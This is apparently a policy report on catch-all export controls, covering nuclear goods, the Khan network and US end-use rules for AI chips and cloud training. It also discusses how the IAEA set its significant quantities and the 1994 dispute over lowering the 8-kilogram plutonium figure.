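A catch-all control covers goods that are not on any list. Suppose a manufacturer receives an order for 300 frequency changers that reach 590 hertz, just under the dual-use list's cut-off of 600. The buyer, a trading company, says they are for a textile mill. If the list were the only rule, the manufacturer could ship them without asking anyone.

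If the manufacturer learns something worrying, such as that the mill has only 20 machines, it has to tell the government or apply for a licence. If an intelligence service has seen the trading company buying for an enrichment programme, the government notifies the manufacturer that this sale needs a licence. In both cases the product stays unlisted, and the manufacturer can go on selling it to other customers.

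Officials then assess the sale much as they would for a listed item. Under the US rule, *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses* (eCFR, an online version of the federal regulations, as of August 2026), they are to consider whether the goods suit the stated use, whether the buyer has a record of clandestine procurement, and what intelligence shows about the importing country's nuclear intentions.

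If a government refuses an export, the buyer can try a manufacturer in another country, so the refusal achieves little unless other governments hear of it. For listed goods, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) have agreed to consult before approving a sale that another member refused. For unlisted goods, the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019) only encourage members to share information about refusals.

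### Knowledge, suspicion and official notice

An exporter has actual knowledge if, for example, the buyer's drawings show an enrichment plant. It has reason to suspect if the order does not fit the stated use. After an official notice, what the exporter knows or suspects no longer matters, because the government has already made the judgement.

American law requires a licence when exporters "know" of a nuclear end use, which includes having "reason to know", according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's copy of the rule. The definition also covers awareness that such a use is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A manufacturer that never asks why a mill with 20 machines wants 300 frequency changers therefore risks being treated as if it knew.

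The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) requires an exporter that is "aware" of a weapons use to notify its government, which decides whether to require a licence. Each member state may also pass a law requiring a licence when the exporter only has "grounds for suspecting" such a use. A company in one member state could therefore have to apply for a licence to fill a suspicious order that a competitor in another could ship without one.

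Under the NSG guidelines, members should require authorisation for unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity. The guidelines do not mention the exporter's knowledge, and each government chooses its own test.

| | United States | European Union | NSG guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear uses covered | Explosives; reactors and some other plants outside safeguards; enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and plutonium fuel even under safeguards | Nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives | Nuclear explosive activity |
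| Exporter's duty without a notice | Get a licence if it knows or has reason to know | Notify the government if aware; some states may require a licence on suspicion | National law decides |
| Official notice | Creates a licence requirement; officials must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days | Creates a licence requirement | National law decides |
| Refusals by other governments | No duty in the rule itself | Member states must examine one another's refusals | Members are encouraged to share them |

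The American and NSG catch-all rules also cover different end uses. If a state builds an enrichment plant outside safeguards and describes it as civil, the American rule covers unlisted pumps for it. The NSG wording would cover them only if officials could connect them to explosives. The NSG's rule for listed goods, by contrast, covers both explosives and fuel-cycle plants outside safeguards.

### From Washington to Göteborg

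The United States introduced a catch-all for nuclear uses in the early 1980s, according to Nilsson's *"Catch All" Controls* (2000), a speech by a Commerce Department official. Officials had realised that foreign programmes could make weapons with common goods that normally needed no licence. They then found that Iraq had used low-level dual-use goods for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, uses that the nuclear rule did not cover.

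In December 1990 the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the licence requirement to exports that might contribute to such weapons. It also introduced civil and criminal penalties for US citizens who knowingly helped missile or chemical weapons programmes. The package was due to take effect by 16 February 1991.

The initiative came as the United States was removing many goods from its control lists at the end of the Cold War. The government processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. Nilsson presents the catch-all as offsetting this loosening, since officials could free ordinary trade and still stop a sale to a weapons programme. The catch-all had no minimum performance threshold, so it still applied to computers that fell below the list limits as those limits rose in the 1990s.

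The European Union included a catch-all in its first common dual-use regime, adopted in December 1994. In 2002, the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological goods, became the first supplier group to adopt one. The NSG followed at its meeting in Göteborg, Sweden, in May 2004. The EU had proposed the measure, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Nuclear Suppliers Group Meet, Discuss Bush Proposals* (2004), and an NSG committee had confirmed agreement on it that March. Nuclear goods, the subject of the original American rule, were therefore among the later goods to get an international catch-all.

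### What the Khan network exposed

In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted on television that he had arranged nuclear supplies to North Korea. His network had operated for more than a decade and had also supplied Iran and Libya. Anthony and Bauer recount in *Transfer controls*, a chapter in an arms control yearbook, that some of his collaborators worked from countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

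A list works best when a complete, recognisable item leaves a member state for its real destination. Khan's network split its orders among companies in several countries, used intermediaries, and had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, which was outside the group. A supplier of metal or workshop equipment might see only a routine order from an ordinary firm. Officials could have recognised the programme by combining the orders, but no single list entry required anyone to combine them.

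The case is better evidence of what lists miss than of what a catch-all would have caught. By then, American law had included a nuclear catch-all for about 20 years, and EU law had included one for nearly ten. When a network hides the final user, the exporter can't see the fact that triggers the rule, so it has nothing to report unless it asks awkward questions or an intelligence service warns it.

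Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, described the supplier system as a non-binding "gentlemen's agreement" that left out many countries with growing industries, and he called for binding controls based on a treaty. In April 2004 the UN Security Council partly met this demand with Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to establish effective export controls but leaves the decision on a particular sale to the exporting state.

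### Patchy evidence of use

There are few public statistics on how often governments stop unlisted goods, and the NSG publishes no total. In a report from before 2002, the US export bureau described itself as "active" in telling other suppliers about refusals to buyers of nuclear concern, so the United States was already doing this before the NSG adopted its rule. EU law provides for an annual report on licensing but allows figures to be kept confidential where they could affect national security or help foreign competitors.

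Nilsson's speech gives a rough upper limit on the number of catch-all cases in the United States. The government processed fewer than 13,000 individual licences of all kinds in 1999, and catch-all cases can have been only some of those. The catch-all could in principle have applied to almost any shipment, since over 95 percent of American exports were not on the Commerce Department's list. A low number of cases could mean that officials chose them well or that exporters rarely noticed anything wrong, and the total is not enough to tell which.

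The evidence of uneven application is stronger, because some of it is in the law. EU states may choose whether an exporter's suspicion is enough to trigger the control. They may also withhold a catch-all decision from other member states if they consider the transaction too sensitive. The American knowledge rule exempts exports to a published list of countries, so a company may need a licence to sell an item to one country but not to another.

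### Objections and replies

Exporters object that they can measure a product against a cut-off but cannot investigate every customer. Nilsson acknowledged that the knowledge test was challenging and that catch-alls had at times burdened industry and government. When companies complained that they did not know which buyers worried officials, the government began sending notices and publishing names. It also issued lists of warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer.

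Publishing names makes compliance easier for honest firms, but a buyer that sees its name learns that it needs a new front company. The absence of a notice does not protect an American exporter that had reason to know its goods were headed for a prohibited use. A large company can pay for a compliance department to manage that risk, while a small one may refuse customers from certain countries.

The rule also depends on intelligence that the exporter may never see. If the intelligence is wrong, a legitimate buyer can lose a contract without learning what to rebut, and an allied government may be asked to respect a refusal whose grounds it cannot check. Officials can fairly reply that a list creates unnecessary licensing work. In the earlier example of 10 dangerous orders among 100,000, a cut-off sends every order to a licensing office, whereas good intelligence could pick out the 10. That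 advantage depends on the quality of the intelligence, and Khan's network ran for over ten years.

Buyers suspect that governments will use such a flexible rule against rivals and spare their friends. The American review factors offer some protection, since they are public and include the buyer's conduct, the suitability of the goods and the importing country's safeguards. But they also include whether the importing country's policies support non-proliferation, which leaves much room for political judgement. The NSG text names no country, but it doesn't prevent members from applying it selectively.

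### End-use rules for AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added end-use rules for supercomputers and chip factories when it introduced its performance limits for AI chips. The Bureau's later text, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (last updated in February 2025), covers a range of chips and computers below those limits. An exporter needs a licence for them if it knows they are going into a supercomputer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

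US regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 × 10^15 operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 × 10^15 on 32-bit numbers, within about 1,200 cubic metres. Fewer than 3,000 Nvidia H100s reach that speed. The threshold applies to the machine the buyer is building, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by shipping slower chips or smaller batches.

The bureau's rules for chip factories address exporters who avoid finding out what a factory makes. A company that knows its products will help make chips in China, but doesn't know whether the factory makes advanced ones, still needs a licence for many kinds of equipment, materials and software.

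Another part of the rule restricts certain advanced chips for companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country, even when the data centre is elsewhere. Ownership is easier to check than intent, but this part applies whatever the company plans to do with the chips, so the charge of discrimination is harder to answer than it is for the nuclear catch-all.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (May 2025) warned that a licence may be needed when someone knows that an AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It covers selling chips to a cloud provider that will train such a model for a company from an embargoed country, and letting that company use chips already installed. It also covers Americans who support the training.

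The statement sets no minimum amount of computing, so a small training run to adapt an existing model could fall under it. It forbids exporters to "self-blind", meaning to avoid learning facts that would create a licence requirement. The bureau can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what others may sell to it, even if the company broke no export rule.

### What a cloud provider knows about a training run

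A cloud provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate a ceiling on training compute. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days can perform at most about 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, since the chips cannot exceed their rated speed. The provider can tell that this rental alone will not reach 10^26.

The provider knows much less about the purpose. Customers encrypt their data and expect the provider not to read their code. Even a provider that did look might see only a general language model being trained on ordinary text, and the model's owner could later adapt it for an intelligence agency. A customer can also rent from three providers through different subsidiaries, so that each provider sees only a third of the work.

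The May 2025 statement may still make providers responsible for finding out more. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reads it as putting them on notice that customers based in China may be training models for military intelligence or weapons, which could let the bureau treat a provider as having known. A cautious provider might ask for the owner's identity and a signed statement of use. A dishonest customer can sign a false statement, so the provider's records of chips and hours are more reliable evidence than what it knows about the customer's intent.

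A treaty's catch-all would work better if it started from facts a provider can observe. For example, a provider would have grounds for a report if companies under common ownership made several rentals, each just below the compute trigger. The provider would not have to guess what a customer's model was for, and officials could combine reports from different providers.

### Accepting another state's judgement

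Governments negotiate a control list in advance, but under a catch-all each national authority decides case by case which goods need a licence, often on evidence it will not share. The 1909 Declaration of London shows how widely states can use such discretion. It sorted goods into those that warring states could seize at sea and those they had to let pass, but it allowed each state to move goods to a stricter list by itself. Evans recounts that nearly all trade became contraband during the First World War.

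Under an AI treaty, a government could also apply a catch-all too leniently to its own leading developer, as it could a purpose test. Other parties might then dispute its conclusion that nothing was wrong.

EU law offers a partial model for handling such disagreements. Before approving a sale, a member state must check whether another has refused an "essentially identical transaction", which means similar goods for the same end user or consignee. If one has, the state consults it, and must explain its decision to the others if it approves the sale anyway. For unlisted surveillance technology, member states have 30 working days to review another state's decision to require a licence, and this period can be extended once by another 30. If all of them agree that such transactions need a licence, the European Commission publishes the details.

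Treaty parties could adopt the duty to consult and explain, but they would first have to agree on which uses of a model justify concern and how much evidence is enough to raise a case, and they would need a secure channel for exchanging that evidence. Requiring unanimity would not work, because the suspected company's government could block every finding. A technical body could instead examine the provider's records of chips, hours and ownership, so that a state could raise a case without revealing its intelligence sources. If the host government did not answer within a fixed period, the treaty could give inspectors access to the site.

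## How the IAEA fixed its significant quantities

### An objective without a number

The IAEA has to decide how large a loss of nuclear material its inspectors must be able to detect. Its agreements with the non-nuclear-weapon parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty follow a model text from 1972, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities. The diversion can be to weapons, to other nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to prove that missing plutonium went into a bomb. The objective also includes deterring diversion through the risk of early detection.

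It does not specify how many kilograms are significant or how many days are timely. The next two paragraphs make material accountancy the main measure, supported by seals and cameras, and require the agency to state how much material is unaccounted for in each part of a plant and how accurate that figure is. An inspector could follow these rules, report that 3 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for, give or take 2, and still have no standard for deciding whether that amount was significant.

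### From a weapons study to a planning guideline

The IAEA took its main figures from a UN study of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had asked a group of experts to report on the effects of using nuclear weapons and on what acquiring them would mean for a state's security and economy. The United Nations (1967) published their unanimous report, delivered on 6 October 1967, with an annex on the basic costs of nuclear warheads.

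The IAEA's "threshold amounts" were roughly the quantities of material required for one nuclear device: 8 kilograms of plutonium, 8 kilograms of uranium-233, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 percent or more). The IAEA later cited a 1967 UN document as the source of these amounts, according to *Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), a critical study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

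The job of putting numbers on paragraph 28 went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA. It worked on the problem for several years, as Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts. SAGSI decided that the objective needed four numbers:

- the significant quantity (SQ), for how much material matters
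- the detection time, for how soon inspectors should discover a loss
- the detection probability, for how likely they should be to discover it
- the false alarm probability, for how often they may suspect a loss that never happened

The group sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. The agency accepted them as guidelines rather than requirements, then included the values in its safeguards glossary, first published in 1980. The IAEA notes in the 2022 edition that the glossary has no legal status and should not be used to settle disputes over the meaning of an agreement.

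The IAEA has kept the provisional figures. In September 1994 Bruno Pellaud, then head of the safeguards department, wrote to Cochran and Paine that the values came from analyses first done more than 25 years earlier. He said the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly and each time found too little reason to change them, after considering the masses, the isotopes, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards. The cost of safeguards doesn't affect how much plutonium a bomb needs, so by Pellaud's account the significant quantity partly reflects how much inspection the agency can afford.

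### The values and their assumptions

The values in the 2022 glossary are the same as those in the 2001 edition.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80 percent plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
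| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The IAEA classes the first three rows as direct-use material, which a state could make into weapon components without enriching it or irradiating it in a reactor. The other four are indirect-use material and would need one of those steps first. Enrichment leaves some of the uranium-235 in the waste, which helps explain why the figure for low-enriched uranium is three times that for highly enriched uranium.

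For enriched uranium, inspectors count only the uranium-235. The significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent or 125 kilograms enriched to 20 percent. For reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 1,875 kilograms of uranium. The significant quantity for natural uranium is ten tonnes, which contains about 71 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the figure for low-enriched uranium. For plutonium, inspectors count all isotopes, unless the material is at least 80 percent plutonium-238, a strong heat source used in spacecraft batteries.

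The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The amount includes material that a state would unavoidably lose while converting it to metal and shaping the parts, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions.

The values are also meant for a state making its first nuclear explosive, as the IAEA official Thomas Shea wrote in 1992 (quoted by Cochran and Paine). In its explanation of the threshold amounts, the agency acknowledged that the nuclear-weapon states had techniques for using less material, but set these aside as "special cases that need not be considered here".

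The significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe it that way. Moore (2025) points out this error in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, and the agency's remark about special cases supports him. The mistake is easy to make because a reader told that a bomb cannot be excluded at 8 kilograms may infer that it can be excluded at 7. Critics argue that even a beginner could make a bomb with less than 8 kilograms.

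### How the figure determines an inspection

The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility has a quantity part and a timeliness part. For the quantity part, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody diverted one significant quantity or more during the material balance period (the time between two full stocktakings, usually a year), and that nobody secretly produced or separated direct-use material at the facility.

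Suppose a store holds 200 sealed cans, each containing 1 kilogram of plutonium. Somebody who wanted 8 kilograms could empty eight cans and refill them with something else of the same weight. Inspectors count the cans, choose some at random and measure the contents. They have to measure 50 cans to have a 90 percent chance of choosing at least one of the eight. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA gave 90 percent as its "high" detection probability and 20 percent as its "low" one. Inspectors would need to measure only six cans to reach the low figure.

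If the significant quantity were 4 kilograms, inspectors would need to measure 87 cans to find one of only four false ones. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require inspections about twice as often, at a huge cost to an agency chronically short of money. In the example of the cans, the extra work comes from larger samples rather than more visits. A lower value could also increase the number of visits, because more sites would hold at least one significant quantity.

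A diverter might take a little plutonium from every can instead of emptying a few, so inspectors cannot rely only on quick checks that show whether plutonium is present. They also have to measure some cans precisely enough to detect a small shortfall.

None of this makes a smaller loss acceptable. With a sample of 50 cans, somebody who emptied six would still face an 83 percent chance of discovery, and somebody who emptied four would face a 69 percent chance. Pellaud wrote in his letter that diverting any amount carries some probability of detection, which rises gradually with the amount instead of jumping at 8 kilograms.

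Plants that handle powder or liquid are harder to check, because measured stocks never match the records exactly. Inspectors therefore must decide how large a difference should count as suspicious. The IAEA usually designs its statistical tests so that the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent or less. If inspectors ran one such test a year at each of 100 plants where no material had been diverted, they could expect up to five false alarms a year. Under the 2001 glossary, a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more counted as a possible anomaly, and the agency could not fully meet its goal for the plant until it had resolved every anomaly of that size.

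### Conversion times and the gap between visits

The timeliness part of the goal depends on conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal components. Discovering months later that plutonium is missing does not help much if it is already in a weapon. The table lists these estimates beside the detection goals in the 2001 glossary. Irradiated fuel is fuel that has been in a reactor, which makes it intensely radioactive and hard to process.

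| Material at the start | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that a state already has the necessary plants, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

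According to the 2001 glossary, detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time, but for metal it does not. If somebody removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection and the next one came a month later, the components could be finished almost three weeks before inspectors arrived. For compounds, the detection goal is more than a week longer than even the longest conversion estimate. The other two goals match the top of their ranges but are much longer than the bottom. Irradiated fuel, for example, might take one month to convert, but inspectors would have three months to notice that it was gone.

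Cochran considers the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal reasonable and calls the one-month goal "puzzling". He reports that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than even these goals required. He also argues that meeting the goals would not be enough, because detection only starts a political process. The agency's staff must write a report for its Board of Governors, the board must take the matter to the UN Security Council, and governments then need time to apply pressure.

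The agency can reply that few states would have everything ready. A government that still had to build a conversion plant would need much longer than ten days, so a monthly inspection could catch it in time. The reply is weaker for a state that has prepared in secret, which is the case the conversion times cover.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary keeps the conversion times but leaves the detection goals out of its section on safeguards concepts. Detection time now means the estimated time available to notice a step towards a weapon, and planners use it to decide how often to carry out each check. Even in 2001, the agency could accept longer detection goals in a state where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

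### Abrupt and protracted diversion

A state could take 8 kilograms of plutonium at once, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or about 670 grams a month for a year, which it calls protracted diversion. The timeliness goal targets abrupt diversion. Inspectors look for it by visiting between the annual stocktakings to check that the large items and stocks are still there. These visits would probably miss the loss of a few hundred grams. To detect protracted diversion, inspectors compare everything that entered and left the plant over the balance period with what remains.

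The 2022 definition of abrupt diversion also covers the removal of less than one significant quantity in a single action, if the amount removed is a large share of the declared stock. If someone removes 5 of a small laboratory's 6 kilograms of plutonium at once, the removal can count as abrupt although it is less than one significant quantity.

Protracted diversion is hardest to detect in large plants, because measurement errors grow with the amount of material while the significant quantity stays the same. According to Cochran, the books and the measured stock at a reprocessing plant usually differ by 0.5 to 1 percent of the material that passes through it. Spent fuel from power reactors is about 1 percent plutonium, so a plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year handles about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The difference would then be 40 to 80 kilograms, or 5 to 10 significant quantities.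 At that scale, inspectors cannot tell from the accounts alone whether 8 kilograms are missing, and they have to rely more on seals, cameras and process monitoring.

The definition of protracted diversion has a time limit, like the yearly floor for heavy-water exports. Someone who took 7 kilograms in each of two consecutive balance periods would have 14 kilograms without taking a significant quantity in either period. Inspectors might still notice, for the reason Pellaud gave, but the quantity goal for a single period does not require them to be able to detect such a diversion.

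A state could also take 4 kilograms from each of two plants. This is one reason Cochran and Paine argue that the significant quantity should be well below the amount needed for a weapon. The agency has dealt with the problem partly by coordinating inspections across a state, which also makes it harder for one plant to lend material to another while inspectors are counting.

### The same figure in state-level safeguards

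Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA developed its Safeguards Criteria, which set out the checks for each type of facility according to the amount and type of material there. The agency assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, so it prescribed the same checks for similar plants in different countries. This treated states equally but concentrated inspections on declared plants. In the 1990s the agency found undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive agreements, and counting declared plutonium more carefully would not have revealed them.

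The agency now plans for each state as a whole. Its analysts identify the plausible ways, called acquisition paths, that a particular state could obtain one significant quantity in metal form. For example, a state might take spent fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant and convert the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. The analysts then set a target for detecting these steps, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

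The amount of checking can therefore differ between two states with identical reactors. Planners consider six factors, including the state's other nuclear facilities, the quality of its accounting system and how well it has cooperated with inspectors. They are supposed to assess these from facts, and the analysis of acquisition paths excludes judgements about whether the state intends to build a weapon. Significant quantities are the same for every state, however advanced its industry.

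The agency first used the term "state-level concept" in its report for 2004. When the director general presented a fuller account to the Board of Governors in 2013, member states asked for clarification. The agency answered with its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which explained that the concept gave neither the agency nor the states any new rights or obligations.

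By the end of 2018 the agency had prepared such plans for 130 states with comprehensive agreements. These states held 97 percent, measured in significant quantities, of the safeguarded material in all states with such agreements, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019). A total in tonnes would have been a poor guide to weapons potential, since 10 tonnes of natural uranium would have counted for 1,250 times as much as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

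While the agency used uniform criteria, its member governments could see how often it met its goals. *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017), by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the safeguards department, reports that in 2000 the agency fully met the quantity goal at 88 percent of the 276 facilities with direct-use material and the timeliness goal at 85 percent. The results were weaker at the plants best suited to making weapons material, where it fully met the quantity goal at six of nine enrichment plants and three of four reprocessing plants. A missed goal meant that inspectors had not completed all the checks they needed to rule out diversion, not that they had found evidence of it.

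By 2010 the agency had stopped reporting results for its quantity and timeliness goals separately, and its report for 2015 contained no results for either. Heinonen notes that the agency's internal guidelines still set minimum goals of both kinds for facilities and for states. He wants the agency to publish the results again so that governments can compare its yearly conclusions with the checks they are based on.

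## The dispute over whether 8 kilograms is too much

### The request of August 1994

Heinonen wanted the IAEA to report more openly on its goals, but two American critics had earlier asked the agency to change them. On 18 August 1994, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), and his colleague Christopher Paine wrote to the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix. They asked him to cut the significant quantities for direct-use material about eightfold, to 1 kilogram of plutonium or uranium-233 and 3 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They made the same request to the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and published their report four days later.

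German police had just seized several batches of nuclear material, apparently smuggled out of Russia. One deal would reportedly have eventually involved 4 kilograms of plutonium. Newspapers compared such amounts with the amount needed for a bomb, which they put at about 6 to 10 kilograms. Under Cochran and Paine's proposal, 4 kilograms was four significant quantities, compared with half of one under the IAEA's 8-kilogram figure. The choice of figure also affected estimates of North Korea's arsenal. The CIA thought the country had separated 8 or 9 kilograms of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs, while the NRDC thought that amount might be enough for five or more.

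Cochran and Paine rejected the IAEA's distinction between beginners and the nuclear-weapon states. They argued that American designers had known how to use less material by the early 1950s and that much of the information had since become public. Safeguards also apply to countries with very advanced industries, such as Japan and Germany. They therefore concluded that the agency should assume any state diverting material had access to advanced technology. They also objected to the allowance for manufacturing losses, because a state can recover much of what it loses.

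American regulators already used thresholds below 8 kilograms at home. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required its strictest security and accounting at any site with at least 2 kilograms of plutonium. The Department of Energy's top category also started at 2 kilograms for plutonium metal, but at 6 kilograms for other chemical forms, such as oxide.

| Figure | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Use |
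|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg | Loss that inspectors plan to detect |
| US Department of Energy statement, 1994 | 4 kg | None given | Amount acknowledged as enough for a weapon |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2 kg | 5 kg | Holding that requires the strictest protection |
| NRDC proposal | 1 kg | 3 kg | Loss that inspectors should plan to detect |

The American security rules support the NRDC's proposal less than they seem to. They apply to the amount a site holds, and it is easy to tell that a site with 50 kilograms is over the limit. The IAEA's figure applies to the amount that may have gone missing, which is much harder to establish.

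### Plutonium stuck in a plant

To show what their change would do, Cochran and Paine described an imaginary plant that makes reactor fuel from about 700 kilograms of plutonium a year. Some of the plutonium sticks inside sealed equipment, so each year about 15 kilograms less comes out than goes in. Instruments measure the trapped material indirectly, to within about 10 percent.

After five years the equipment holds 75 kilograms, give or take 7.5. The uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year and reaches 8 kilograms about four months later. From then on, the operator could have removed a full significant quantity without the measurements revealing it. The IAEA would have to ask for a shutdown so that staff could clean out the equipment and weigh what was inside.

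With a significant quantity of 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would pass the limit after eight months, and the shutdown would come within the first year. Under the existing figure of 8 kilograms, inspectors would wait about four years longer. In that time, another 6 kilograms, which Cochran and Paine counted as enough for six bombs, could disappear within the measurement error.

Their arithmetic assumes that the instruments are wrong by the same proportion every year, as they would be if badly calibrated. If staff measured each year's deposit separately and the errors were independent, some of the errors would cancel out, and the uncertainty after five years would be about 3.4 kilograms (1.5 × √5).

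The example, however, leaves out errors in measuring what enters and leaves the plant, as Cochran and Paine acknowledge. A half-percent error in measuring the input alone would come to 3.5 kilograms a year. Inspectors at such a plant could not use the accounts to detect the loss of 1 kilogram, however often staff cleaned the equipment.

### The agency's two answers

IAEA spokesman David Kyd conceded almost at once to the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Cochran and Paine reprinted, that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said, adding that they set the benchmarks. An expert group had recommended the values, but governments pay for the inspections and sit on the agency's board.

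According to Kyd, the IAEA's 121 member states preferred the higher figures partly because of cost. The agency spent $68 million a year on inspections and had 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries. Kyd thought the cost could easily double if inspectors had to account for cumulative losses at lower levels. The article gives no calculation for that estimate.

Bruno Pellaud, the head of safeguards, replied to the NRDC by letter on 13 September. He said that repeated reviews had found too little reason to change the values, and pointed out that the significant quantity works together with two other settings, the probability of detection and the time allowed for it. The agency was already studying the technical, legal and financial effects of changing such settings, as part of a larger reform it would put to its board in March 1995. The board approved new measures that year,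 but the significant quantities stayed the same.

Pellaud did not dispute the NRDC's estimate of how much material a bomb needs. Like Kyd, he gave cost as one reason for keeping the values.

He is right that inspectors might detect a diversion of any size, but the chance can be low for small amounts. In the earlier example of the 200 cans, someone who emptied only one would have a 25 percent chance of being caught. Whether that is good enough depends on how much plutonium is dangerous, which was the question the NRDC had asked.

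### Weapons experts and the plutonium industry

Most weapons experts whom reporters consulted favoured a lower figure, though not necessarily 1 kilogram. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, said the plutonium value should fall at least to 4 kilograms, and perhaps somewhat lower, if it was meant to represent a hazardous amount. William Quirk of the Livermore weapons laboratory cared more about public discussion than about the exact number, but he would lower the figure if that was economically feasible. O'Leary asked her department's experts to review the question.

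Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, vehemently disagreed. He accepted that sophisticated designers could use less material but said it was not clear that terrorist groups could. He said announcing a lower standard would be a "self-deluding mistake". His objection makes sense for smuggled plutonium, which was in the news that month. It is weaker for IAEA safeguards, because a government diverting material would have its own laboratories and engineers.

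The sharpest attack came from the reprocessing industry, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Marilyn Meigs, an official at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, told the New York Times that "the hidden agenda is to shut down the reprocessing industry". She said companies would have to refit their factories and vehicles with instruments that could measure smaller quantities, and that nobody would pay the cost. She added that no one had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site, and she thought governments should work on getting renegade states to accept the existing safeguards.

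Cochran said the world would be better off without weapons-usable material in commerce, and that if governments insisted on using it, safeguards should rest on "hard facts, not myths". His opposition to the material doesn't affect how much plutonium a bomb needs, but Meigs was right that the change could threaten her industry.

A figure lower than 8 kilograms would make it harder for large plants to pass a strict accounting test. Even with the 8-kilogram figure, plants that process more than about 100 tonnes of fuel a year might not pass, according to *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. If measurement errors grow in proportion to the fuel, a 4-kilogram figure would lower that limit to about 50 tonnes, and a 1-kilogram figure to about 12. Commercial plants process hundreds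 of tonnes. Their owners could reply, as many observers did, that cameras, seals and design checks also count, so a plant that fails the accounting test can still be adequately safeguarded.

Meigs's claim about past diversions is harder to assess. The lack of known diversions is some evidence against large losses, but inspectors would probably have missed some small ones. Iraq had also reprocessed a small amount of plutonium in violation of its safeguards agreement.

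### What the American 4 kilograms means

The US Department of Energy had acknowledged a lower figure six months before the NRDC's letter. A classification bulletin of 8 February 1994 allowed officials to say that 4 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a nuclear weapon. The government made no such statement about uranium-235.

Moore calls the 4-kilogram figure the "DOE SQ" and attributes its difference from the IAEA's value to different assumptions about the adversary. The name is slightly misleading because the Department of Energy was stating how much plutonium can be enough for a weapon, whereas the IAEA's figure also includes material lost in making one. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore warned that the significant quantity is not automatically 4 kilograms just because a weapon can contain that amount.

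Losses can't easily explain the whole gap, however. A state that lost a quarter of its plutonium would need 5.3 kilograms to finish with 4. It would need 8 only if it lost half, and it could recover much of what it lost. The rest of the gap comes from the assumption that the state is a beginner.

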